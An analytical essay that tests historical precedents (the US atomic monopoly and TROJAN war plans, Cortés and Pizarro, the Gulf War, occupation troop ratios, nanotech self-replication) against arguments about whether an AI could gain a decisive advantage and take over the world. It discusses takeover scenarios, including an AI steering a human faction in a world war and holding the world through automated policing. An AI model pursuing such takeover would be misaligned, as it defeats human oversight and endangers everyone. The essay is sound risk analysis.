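Much of the rest was political and organisational. *Building a strategic air force* (Moody, 1995), the air force's official history of the period, dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than two years after Hiroshima. Moody attributes the timing to the difficult reorganisation of the armed forces after the war, since the organisation, money and technical knowledge did not exist until the end of 1947. Tight budgets slowed the work even after that, and he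 considers the Korean War essential to completing it.

Once the government decided to build more bombs, the stockpile grew quickly, from 13 in the middle of 1947 to 170 two years later. In 1946 the United States had been limited mainly by a shortage of plutonium and of people who knew how to use it. By 1949 the harder problem was getting the bombs to their targets and following up the attack.

### What American planners expected the bombs to do

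In September 1945, a group of American planners tried to work out how many atomic bombs the country needed. They did not attempt an estimate for a long war of attrition. Groves read their study and thought the number they asked for was excessive. Later estimates were still high. According to American Diplomacy, officials in 1946 and 1947 thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about four hundred bombs, but the United States then had cores for fewer than a dozen.

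The US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved their first emergency plan for a war with the Soviet Union in May 1948. The plan, codenamed HALFMOON, assumed that the Soviet army would overrun western Europe and that the western allies had too few troops to stop it. Allied soldiers in Germany would fall back to the Rhine, then to French and Italian ports, and leave by sea. American bombers would begin their offensive within about fifteen days of the war's start. By the end of the first year, the United States would have raised roughly eleven new divisions, which it might use to recover the oil of the Middle East.

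In January 1949 the Joint Chiefs replaced HALFMOON with TROJAN, an updated plan that added a detailed atomic offensive. The offensive called for 133 bombs on industrial targets in 70 Soviet cities, with eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The first strike, of 20 to 25 bombs, would come by the ninth day, and Strategic Air Command expected to finish the atomic phase in about thirty days. The Joint Chiefs believed that the existing stockpile and two months of wartime production would supply enough bombs.

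James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that air power could win a war by itself and had already asked for an independent study of what such an offensive would achieve. Six officers, two from each of the army, navy and air force, carried it out under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon. In their report, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated the effects of a complete and successful attack:

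- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- Oil refining would suffer especially badly, and aviation fuel would soon become critically short.
- The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired", although shortages would weaken it later.
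- The attack would not by itself bring about surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold over the people.

The committee expected bombing to convince most people that Soviet propaganda was true and make them more willing to fight. It still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought that early use would greatly reduce casualties among the forces fighting alongside the bombers. It believed that defeating the Soviet Union would take a combined military, political and economic effort, with the air offensive as one important part.

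These estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The original document, unlike a later transcription with deletions, shows that Harmon and colleagues also assumed a circular error probable of 3,000 feet, meaning half the bombs would land within that distance of the aiming point. Both assumptions made the forecast an upper limit on what the plan could do. The psychological conclusions were less certain. The Joint Chiefs accepted them as the best available but described them as informed opinions on an "abstruse and controversial matter". They also pointed out that so much destruction in so short a time might slow Soviet recovery considerably.

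The services also disagreed about whether the bombers could reach their targets. The air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, was sure that they could, because he believed that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet and that the Soviet Union had hardly any fighters able to operate at night or in bad weather. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, replied that known facts did not support Vandenberg's assumptions. Each man had a budget to protect, but in March 1949 the Joint Intelligence Committee largely sided with Denfeld. It thought the air force's overall picture of Soviet defences was accurate, but based on so little information that the real defences might well be stronger.

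A new research body, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, produced a more careful estimate in February 1950. Its analysts had so little intelligence to work with that they had to invent two levels of Soviet air defence and calculate the results for each. They concluded that 70 to 85 per cent of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the target area, provided the air force first corrected shortages of bases, transport aircraft and fuel. Each bomb would destroy half to two-thirds of an industrial target. The attackers could expect to lose about 30 per cent of their bombers at night and 50 per cent by day.

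The group was studying a later and larger plan, so its figures fit TROJAN only roughly. They imply that between 93 and 113 of TROJAN's 133 bombs would have landed in the right areas. That attack would have been terrible, but smaller than the one the Harmon committee had already judged insufficient to force a surrender.

The Joint Chiefs approved the later plan, OFFTACKLE, in December 1949, a few months after the Soviet test. It called for dropping 292 atomic bombs and more than 17,000 tons of conventional bombs in the first three months. Even so, the planners did not expect to land an army in western Europe until about two years into the war, when they would have about 41 divisions and 63 groups of tactical aircraft. They expected the campaign to resemble the one against Germany. The board responsible for industrial mobilisation examined another two-year plan from the same period and calculated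 that after two years the country would be 4.2 million people short of what the plan required.

None of these plans was a plan for conquest. HALFMOON aimed to push the Soviet Union back at least to its 1939 borders and make it give up aggression. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy that ruled out starting a war and did not require the Joint Chiefs to plan for unconditional surrender or the occupation of Soviet territory. Staff officers therefore did not work out what an occupation would require, and the plans contain little direct evidence of whether the United States could have managed one. But the two-year timetable covered only the return to western Europe, and an army would have had to advance much further to occupy the Soviet Union.

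The American nuclear arsenal became far more destructive after the Soviet Union acquired its own bombs and ended the monopoly. According to Burr, the stockpile reached 720 bombs in Truman's last year in office, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. In the mid-1950s, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12* forecast that an American attack would destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities and kill about 60 million people, more than twenty times as many as the Harmon committee had expected.

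### Whether a four-year lead was decisive

Christiano's 2018 post started a long argument about whether the monopoly had been a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a four-year lead in nuclear weapons probably was one, though his best guess was that two years would not have been enough. He thought a lead in any other technology would have to be much longer. He admitted that he did not know the history well and asked for corrections.

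A reader told him that the United States "did not and could not have used" its bombs to assert superiority. The reader argued that it had fewer than a hundred as late as 1948, each of about 20 kilotons, and that slow bombers would have had to carry them past the new jet fighters. He was not sure that even one would have arrived. The 1950 evaluation suggests that this doubt was excessive, though its estimates of the defences were partly guesses. The rest of the objection agrees with the official record.

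Another reader argued that the Soviet army could have responded to an attack on Moscow by invading western Europe, and that much of the Soviet bomb project was at secret sites that American bombers could not have found. The same reader argued that the Americans did not know how long their lead would last, since some planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty years to build a bomb. On this view, the kind of advantage Christiano had in mind would have taken about ten years to develop, but the lead lasted only four.

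The most determined defender of Christiano's view replied that these counts of bombs and aircraft describe a country that had already chosen not to exploit its advantage. A government bent on victory, he argued, would have kept its factories on a wartime footing, maintained its bombs, and used its fighters to clear the way for the bombers. He also thought the critics overestimated what victory required, since the United States needed only to make the Soviet Union surrender, not to destroy it. He believed that about a dozen well-maintained bombs on the capital and the main centres of war production would have been enough.

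He was right that peacetime choices explain a good part of the shortage. Between the middle of 1948 and the middle of 1949 the stockpile grew by 120 bombs, or ten a month. If the United States had reached that rate in the middle of 1946, it would have had TROJAN's 133 bombs by about the middle of 1947, two years before the Soviet test. This estimate is probably too generous, because Hanford had problems in 1946 that no political decision could have fixed at once. Still, a determined government could have built a serious atomic force well within the four years.

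His lower bar is harder to defend. The Harmon committee considered an attack with about ten times as many bombs as he thought sufficient, including eight on Moscow, and did not expect a surrender. Its members may have misjudged Soviet morale, since nobody had evidence about how a great power would behave under such an attack. The only real case was evidence against their view, because Japan surrendered five days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Moody finds the record of attempts to break a population's will by bombing unpromising, but allows that Hiroshima and Nagasaki may be an exception.

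Japan had already lost the war when the atomic bombs fell in August 1945. American bombers had burned its cities, and the Allies were preparing to invade in November. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had just defeated Germany and had a huge army in the middle of Europe. Two bombs may be enough to make a beaten government surrender but not enough to defeat a country that is still strong.

Members of an online reading group argued over the Soviet case in Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more before the Soviet Union could recover. Another member, Lumifer, answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing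 to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He thought that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it and might have encouraged Stalin to take the rest of Europe.

The comparison with 1941 is imperfect. The Soviet Union recovered from the German invasion with the help of American supplies, which it would not have received in a war against the United States. Germany also took more than a year to do its damage, which left time to move factories east, whereas the attack planned in TROJAN would have taken thirty days. But the scale of the losses supports Lumifer. The Soviet government survived a war that killed some 27 million of its citizens, about ten times the number the Harmon committee expected the atomic offensive to kill.

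After winning, the United States would also have had to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. One participant in the later debate thought the United States might have frightened the Soviet Union out of building a bomb, but could not see how it would have stopped Britain, China and India from building theirs. American intelligence could have missed their programmes. In 1968 the Central Intelligence Agency reported that Israel might start a nuclear weapons programme within several years, when, according to this participant, Israel had already built a bomb in 1966. Christiano's defender replied that inspectors from an unchallenged United States could have gone wherever they liked. That may be true, but it assumes that the United States had already won, which was the point in dispute.

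Another reader questioned whether the bomb was special, arguing that a four-year lead in fighters, tanks, manufacturing or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War. If so, the length of a lead matters more to winning a war than the energy in the weapon. The American lead in 1945 was also narrower than these hypothetical leads. It covered one weapon, while the Soviet Union had a larger army and was building good jet fighters.

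Both sides of the wider dispute can cite this case because they date it from different events. Believers in sudden conquest start from the breakthrough in July 1945, when the United States tested a weapon that had no weaker predecessor and that no rival would have for four years. Sceptics start from the usable force, which took until about 1950 to assemble, and even with that force a long war was expected. In terms of the argument from precedent, preparation took longer than the four-year lead at the pace the United States chose. A faster pace might have made the bombs and bombers ready within those four years, but it would have done much less about the armies.

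The evidence therefore counts against the United States having had a decisive strategic advantage before 1949, most strongly for the first two or three years, when the stockpile was tiny. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the country could have gained one by mobilising for the purpose, because nobody tried and the officers who wrote the plans worked within peacetime budgets. One of Christiano's critics thought the delay in building a stockpile made the bomb a poor guide to AI, because a developer can copy finished software at once, while a finished bomb design still requires a plant like Hanford to make the plutonium.

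### Panama as the sole nuclear power

Yudkowsky returned to the bomb in 2008, while debating AI with Hanson. He wrote that it had given the United States "a supreme military advantage" for an instant at the end of the Second World War, and that no lead in computing had ever given anyone such an advantage. A reader asked him whether Japan could have conquered the world if it had got the bomb in late 1945 instead of the United States. The reader also asked whether Panama could have done so as the only nuclear power in 1945 and, if not, whether the bomb had really given anyone a supreme advantage.

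Asking what Panama could have done with the atomic bomb in 1945 separates the effect of the breakthrough from the effect of everything else the United States had. Panama had no long-range bombers, no chain of island bases, and no industry that could have produced plutonium month after month. With the bomb, it might have destroyed an invader's nearest cities, but it could not have reached Moscow or London, let alone governed them. The United States had the bombers, bases and industry before it had the bomb. The plane that bombed Hiroshima was a type the army had ordered years earlier for conventional bombing, and it took off from Tinian, a Pacific island that American troops had captured in 1944.

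Another reader thought that getting the bomb in late 1945 would have made Japan's imminent and certain defeat slower and less certain, since Japan could have used it against the American fleet but had already lost almost everything else. He found it hard to say what Japan could not have done if it had got the bomb in 1943. He thought Panama with the bomb would have been supreme in its region, where nobody would have dared to attack it, but that it had too few people and too little means of delivery to take over the world.

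These answers separate deterrence from conquest more clearly than the American record does. A handful of bombs might be enough to make a small country safe, but conquest also depends on a country's economy and conventional forces. In 1945 the United States already had the world's strongest economy and its largest navy and bomber force. Any dominance it might have won with the bomb would have depended on these advantages as much as on the scientific breakthrough.

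When Fox offered the atomic bomb as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have used it to dominate the world, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world. A small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to do the same, because the scientists at Los Alamos knew how to build the weapon but had no air force to deliver it. The same difficulty applies to the small laboratories that some writers on nanotechnology imagined as conquerors.

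## Rapid victories by forces with better weapons

In April 1519 about five hundred Spaniards landed in Mexico, and less than two and a half years later they and their allies held the capital of an empire of several million people. In February 1991 an American-led army defeated the Iraqi army in a ground war of about a hundred hours. Germany and the United States took years to arm against opponents with similar weapons, but a force whose weapons the enemy cannot match may need less time.

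### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo uses the stories of three conquerors to argue against the view that a group must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over.

Hernán Cortés landed with 13 horses and a few cannon, in defiance of his superiors. On the march inland he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him in Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The city rose against the Spaniards in mid-1520, and they fought their way out with heavy losses. They found shelter and allies in the city of Tlaxcala. In May 1521 Cortés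 began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He told the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him, killed his attendants and held him hostage for months. After murdering him, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

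Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and got more help from home. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. His opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did, though Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Afonso de Albuquerque*, he left Goa for Malacca in April 1511 with about 1,200 men and 17 or 18 ships, took the city by 24 August, and stayed until November preparing its defences.

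Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's progress when he writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. *Afonso de Albuquerque*, a biographical page from About the North, says that Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, was too strongly defended for him to take, and that his 1513 expedition into the Red Sea never met the enemy fleet. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

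Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had gained from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing around Africa, capturing ports and building forts.

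He also denies that he picked three lucky cases. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, so he could not have left out many failures on that scale. This is a fair answer for the Americas but less convincing for Asia, where Albuquerque never tried to conquer the empires he fought.

### Disease, allies and hostages

Several readers told Kokotajlo that disease was the main reason the Spaniards won. He answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that the Spaniards still had to fight their way back in against a huge army. He conceded that smallpox may have helped them dominate the region afterwards. The objection is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic arrived before the Spaniards.

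Kokotajlo's main reply was that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque took only ports, while Kokotajlo's other cases, in which disease did play a part, were conquests of empires. The political scientist Jason Sharman found that Europeans of this period built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority, according to StrategyPage's review of his 2019 book. Elsewhere, the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Chinese were building the land empires.

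Sharman also doubts the importance of European methods of war. He argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the features historians use to define Europe's military revolution were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Kokotajlo could accept this, since he never thought the technological gap was overwhelming. It is harder to accept for anyone who cites Cortés to show what better weapons can do.

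The Spaniards' reliance on allies is a bigger problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that many thousands of black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

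The same objection came up in Katja Grace's 2014 reading group, after Joshua Fox cited the Spaniards as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Fox argued that their victories were not a fluke, because a few hundred men had defeated millions twice. One member replied that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers, mistakenly believing they would keep a favoured position afterwards. Kokotajlo later answered that an AI trying to take over would have local help too. Its campaign might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the war ended.

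Kokotajlo is right that Cortés's reliance on allies doesn't disqualify the precedent. A later conqueror could also recruit allies, since every large state has enemies and discontented citizens. But the Tlaxcalans brought Cortés trained warriors, food, a base and leaders whom those warriors already obeyed. These take a long time to create, and Cortés could skip much of that work because his allies had already done it. Allies can also leave, as some cities did after joining Cortés. A group that needs a hundred local fighters for each of its own has to keep them on its side until it can do without them.

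Another member of the reading group pointed out that the Spaniards won by killing enemy leaders or holding them hostage. This worked better in Peru than in Mexico. The Inca emperor's soldiers held back, perhaps because they feared for his life, and his captors issued orders through him for months. In Tenochtitlan the people rebelled while the emperor was still a prisoner, and his death did not end the war. Holding the emperor gave Cortés time, but he still needed a siege and a very large army to take the city.

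The conquest was still incomplete after the two capitals fell. Restall calls the belief that it was complete "the myth of completion". SuperSummary's guide to his book cites a letter in which Cortés was still strengthening fortifications and relying on native allies a year after capturing Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards mostly left native communities to run their own affairs and took labour and crops from them. In a passage quoted by the blog Far Outliers (2012), Restall writes that native people saw the Spanish presence as "a protracted invasion" and responded with a mixture of accommodation and resistance.

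Kokotajlo read several histories after writing his essay and said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, that his overall opinion had not changed. Part of his case is consistent with Restall's evidence. A conqueror can take a country's labour and wealth long before controlling every village, and the Aztec state was gone by the end of 1521. But a forecast about world conquest needs to distinguish between breaking the main enemy army, which took the Spaniards little more than two years in Mexico, and keeping control of what they had won, which took generations.

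### The Gulf War and the Battle of 73 Easting

The Gulf War involved a much larger technological gap and no great epidemic. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, uses the war in his essay series *Situational Awareness* to illustrate the military advantage he expects from superintelligence. *AGI as National Security* summarises his argument that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years gave the American-led coalition total dominance over an army of similar size. By the same argument, a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive, because superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into a few years.

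In the 1991 Gulf War, 795,000 coalition troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks and lost 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the American defence analyst Stephen Biddle examines how much of this result came from technology. He calculates that the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself famous as a rout.

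About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard lost less than a quarter of its tanks, so air power had not destroyed the Iraqi army before the ground attack. Better tanks alone do not explain the result either. The US Marines fought mostly in tanks of 1960s design, without the army's new guns, armour and sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the army did. In hundreds of exercises in the California desert, American units with the newest tank almost always lost to a well-trained opposing force equipped to simulate the Iraqis' Soviet-made tank.

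The political scientist John Mueller drew the opposite lesson from the war, arguing in *The Perfect Enemy* that it chiefly showed how easy it is to run over an army without effective defences, planning, morale or leadership. Biddle agrees that the Iraqis fought badly but not that they refused to fight. He thinks new technology had greatly worsened the consequences of mistakes that earlier armies had often survived.

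He tested this on the Battle of 73 Easting. On the afternoon of 26 February 1991, three troops of an American cavalry regiment came out of a sandstorm and met a brigade of the Iraqi Republican Guard. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one Bradley.

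The US Army and two defence research bodies then reconstructed the battle, minute by minute and vehicle by vehicle, as a computer simulation. This let analysts change one thing, rerun the battle and count the losses. Biddle looked at two Iraqi errors. The crews had parked behind piles of sand on the surface, which marked their positions and did not stop shells, instead of digging their vehicles into the ground. Their forward observers also failed to warn them of the attack.

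He also varied two American advantages, thermal sights and control of the air. Thermal sights detect heat, so American gunners could see through the sandstorm. Control of the air had made Iraqi crews leave their vehicles to shelter from bombing, so many vehicles were probably empty when the tanks arrived. In another run he kept the technology and the errors the same but spread out the American formation, as a less skilled force might have done. The regiment had 68 armoured vehicles in the battle.

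| Simulated battle | American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | Thermal sights and air control | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air control | None | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air control | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air control | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | Air control only | Poor positions | 39 |
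| E | Air control only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| F | Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| G | Thermal sights and air control, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

In run A, the Americans kept all their technology but lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights cannot detect a tank dug in below ground level. The tank comes up to fire only when its crew has spotted a target, and by then the attackers are close and have lost their advantage in range.

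How much each American advantage mattered depended on which mistakes the Iraqis made. Without thermal sights, American losses rose by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis had neither warning nor good positions, and by about 37 when they had warning but poor positions. A single error was still enough to ruin the Iraqis when they faced the full range of American technology. Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but have much less effect on a war between skilled ones.

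The defenders in run A are less realistic than they may sound. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), a reply to critics, explains that the program gave troops American levels of skill unless the analysts added errors. Run A therefore shows what American-quality soldiers could have done with Iraqi equipment, and the real Iraqi army could not have reached that standard just by digging in and posting better lookouts.

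One of those critics, Daryl Press, argued that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Biddle answered that he was trying to explain the coalition's tiny losses, since nobody had been surprised that it won. Press's question matters more for predicting conquest, and there the war supports Aschenbrenner, because the coalition would very probably have beaten Iraq even with ten times the casualties.

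The losses would matter more to a power that had to defeat everyone, because it would face skilled armies as well as unskilled ones and could not sustain many victories in which it lost most of its attacking force. But Biddle removed only two advantages, and the Iraqis could have countered both. His experiment does not cover a weapon that digging in and posting lookouts could not defeat, which is the sort of weapon Aschenbrenner has in mind.

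### Winning in Iraq and controlling it

The 1991 coalition freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove him, and American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Carl Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, estimates that about 201 coalition troops and 11,000 to 15,000 Iraqis were killed from 19 March to 1 May. American troops stayed until the end of 2011, fighting an insurgency for much of that time.

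Some analysts saw the problem early. CSBA's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an assessment by a Washington defence research group, warned that the US military preferred to defeat an enemy in the field and leave quickly, and would have to give up that habit. An essay in The New York Review of Books divided a war into deployment, build-up, decisive combat and the period after combat, and criticised the planners for neglecting the last. It argued that destroying the enemy's forces is necessary for victory but not sufficient.

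Afghanistan had followed a similar course. According to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003), 300 American special forces, with modern aircraft, guided bombs and Northern Alliance fighters, were enough to bring down the Taliban. By mid-2003, the country had 15,000 American and allied soldiers.

As in Mexico, the small force had local allies, who are easy to overlook. Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, notes that Bosnian and Kosovar troops also fought on the ground in the wars of the 1990s, but that Americans still believed they could win largely from the air.

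James Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, had already tried to work out how many people it takes to keep order. The RAND analyst argued that the number depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force is guarding and policing ordinary people. He compared past cases by the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants:

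- Everyday policing in the United States took 2.3 officers.
- The American constabulary in occupied Germany had 2.2.
- The American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 had 6.6.
- Britain had about 20 in Malaya in 1952, and about 20 in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years.

Later writers turned the top of this range into a requirement. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that Quinlivan applied 20 troops per 1,000 residents to Iraq in 2003 and calculated a need for 500,000 foreign troops. The Cato Institute's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces* puts the American force there at about 150,000 when Baghdad fell, which is roughly 6 per 1,000. American military doctrine later recommended 20 to 25 per 1,000, though the U.S. Army cautioned that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation.

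The evidence for a threshold of 20 troops per thousand inhabitants is thin. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said that enough troops were necessary for success but did not guarantee it. Germany needed only a tenth as many troops per head as Malaya, because the defeated population mostly obeyed. Troop numbers were also not the only cause of Iraq's troubles. In May 2003 the occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army, which put hundreds of thousands of armed men out of work. The Spaniards in Mexico, by contrast, had kept most local institutions running.

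### The number needed to hold the world

For a world of 8.2 billion people, Quinlivan's higher ratio gives

8,200,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 164,000,000 security personnel.

That is nearly half the population of the United States. If the troops served six-month tours with a year at home in between, as in one of Quinlivan's examples, the conqueror would need three times as many, or 492 million. Even at the ratio from occupied Germany, the conqueror would need 18 million. Quinlivan thought some individual countries were already too populous for any outside force to stabilise.

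The conqueror could use local people for some of this force, since the ratio includes local police and soldiers. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time personnel were police and special constables. A conqueror could leave governments in place, as the Spaniards often did, and make their police work for it, but it would then have to keep tens of millions of armed locals loyal. It could also settle for stopping its rivals from rebuilding their weapons, which would mean watching laboratories, factories and barracks instead of every town. The calculation applies only if the conqueror wants the population alive.

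Otherwise it would have to automate the work. At the higher ratio, holding the world with one million people would require each person, using machines, to do the work of 164. Aerial surveillance would replace only part of that work. Machines would also have to guard towns and roads, patrol crowded settlements without proper streets, control people's movements, and find out who was organising resistance. They would have to carry supplies to places without ports or depots, and supervise any remaining local police.

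Quinlivan wrote in 1995 that there was no alternative to infantry for most of the work of keeping order. The aim of that work is to let ordinary civil life go on, so machines that replaced infantry would need to tell a funeral from a riot and a shopkeeper from a courier. Better weapons alone would not provide this ability, but a breakthrough that produced a cheap substitute for human soldiers and police might, once somebody had built millions of the machines.

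### When the preparation happened

Cortés and Pizarro are counterexamples to the premise that past bids for conquest took years of preparation, if preparation means building up forces against a particular enemy. Neither spent years building an army to attack the state he overthrew. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 assembled its forces in less than six months. Iraq could see the build-up, but the warning helped it little.

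The premise is better supported if preparation includes everything that made the victory possible. The Portuguese had a century of practice along the African coast, the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the coalition's soldiers had trained for years against a simulated Soviet-equipped enemy. These preparations were long, but the victors made most of them for other purposes and before choosing the eventual target. The Aztecs and Incas could not have seen any of them. A forecaster who expects several years between a breakthrough and a war, because past wars took that long to prepare, would therefore be wrong if the breakthrough's holder already had trained forces or could quickly recruit someone else's.

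Slow consolidation supports the sceptics less than it appears to. Spain took forty years after Pizarro's arrival to gain full control of Peru, but the Incas lost their best chance of winning in the first few. A slow conquest protects the conqueror's rivals only while they can still fight back, and an attacker that has disarmed them all can complete it at any pace.

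## How far a breakthrough can shorten preparation

In the Second World War, many American weapons took two to three years to reach full production. Drexler expected self-replicating machines and design-ahead to remove most of that wait. If he was right, a new weapon would not need years of preparation, and the second premise of the argument from precedent would be false.

### Self-replication and design-ahead

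An ordinary factory turns out goods at a steady rate. A machine that copies itself produces faster and faster, because every copy starts copying too. After n rounds one machine has become 2ⁿ machines, and 20 rounds give 1,048,576, or about a million. So

time from one machine to a million ≈ 20 × doubling time.

The doubling time also determines how much of an advantage a head start gives. If two groups grow at the same pace, the leader's stock is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times its rival's.

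| Doubling time | From one machine to a million | Leader's stock compared with a rival one week behind |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 20 years | 1.01 times as large |
| A month | 20 months | 1.17 times as large |
| A day | 20 days | 128 times as large |

A self-replicating machine can be slow to multiply. In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a 2003 message, Hanson considered a plant that could copy itself within a year. He accepted that full self-reproduction could give the first commercial or military power to develop it a large and sudden cost advantage, but how sudden would depend on the reproduction time. If each plant made one copy a year, even a state that started with a thousand plants would wait a decade for a million.

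The doubling time might also fall as production grows. Foresight Institute's *Limited expensive nanofactories* describes a "Zeno's Factory". If a more complex design is available, it is always more efficient to use simple replicators to build it than to keep copying the simple ones. Each generation is then bigger, more specialised and quicker to reproduce. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the infinite series would take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. A real factory would run out of energy or materials long before that. It would also need a new working design for every generation, so the faster it grew, the sooner design work would limit its growth.

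Drexler's answer to that problem was design-ahead, in which engineers use known physics to design machines that nobody can build yet and check the designs by calculation and simulation. A state that had done this would have designs ready when it built its first assembler. But rivals can also design ahead without an assembler, so the practice shortens everyone's preparation and favours the leader only if the leader has a better set of designs.

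### Yudkowsky's objections to his own scenario

In 1997 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to subdue an enemy within days. He was more careful in *Total Nano Domination*, an essay from his 2008 debate with Hanson. He asked whether nanotechnology would develop like computing, which spread so widely that no country gained a lasting military advantage from it, or whether a small group could get far ahead of everyone else.

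He saw a reason to worry about nanotechnology that did not apply to making cars or software. A company with better software still has to buy chips and electricity, and it cannot make its suppliers improve any faster. A molecular factory could take atoms from its surroundings and build its own solar cells. Its owner could then reinvest every improvement without waiting for anyone else.

Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines, with one succeeding a week before the others. He gave several reasons why a week might not be enough time to take over the world, even though he cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some kinds of replicator could spread across the Earth in two days.

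To take over the world, the owner of a replicator would also need weapons, surveillance, or some other way to govern, all of which require a great deal of design and engineering. Yudkowsky thought a week might be nowhere near enough time for this, unless somebody had already published fully debugged designs that the new machines could build.

Self-replication is also a matter of degree. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. A machine that made all its parts and assembled a copy of itself overnight could become a million machines in about 20 days, if each copy did the same. If each machine needs a chip from a supplier that can deliver only a thousand a day, a million machines will take about a thousand days, or nearly three years.

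Countries moving through these stages together would stay fairly close. Yudkowsky expected that by the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, many others would have machines that could copy themselves from prepared feedstock. All would still have their nuclear missiles, which would deter anyone whose nanotechnology was still crude. A reader added that the first full replicators would probably work only under carefully controlled temperature, humidity and supply, and that many more inventions would be needed before a machine could copy itself in a rainforest.

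Yudkowsky thought a gradual ascent was possible mainly because of the difficulty of debugging. He found Drexler's technical assumptions suitably cautious, except for the assumption that a failed part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. He pointed out that programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want.

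His objection is especially damaging to design-ahead. Engineers can show that a design obeys known physics before they have the tools to build it, but they can't run it to see what goes wrong. The faults their models leave out will appear only after the breakthrough, when the lead is already shrinking.

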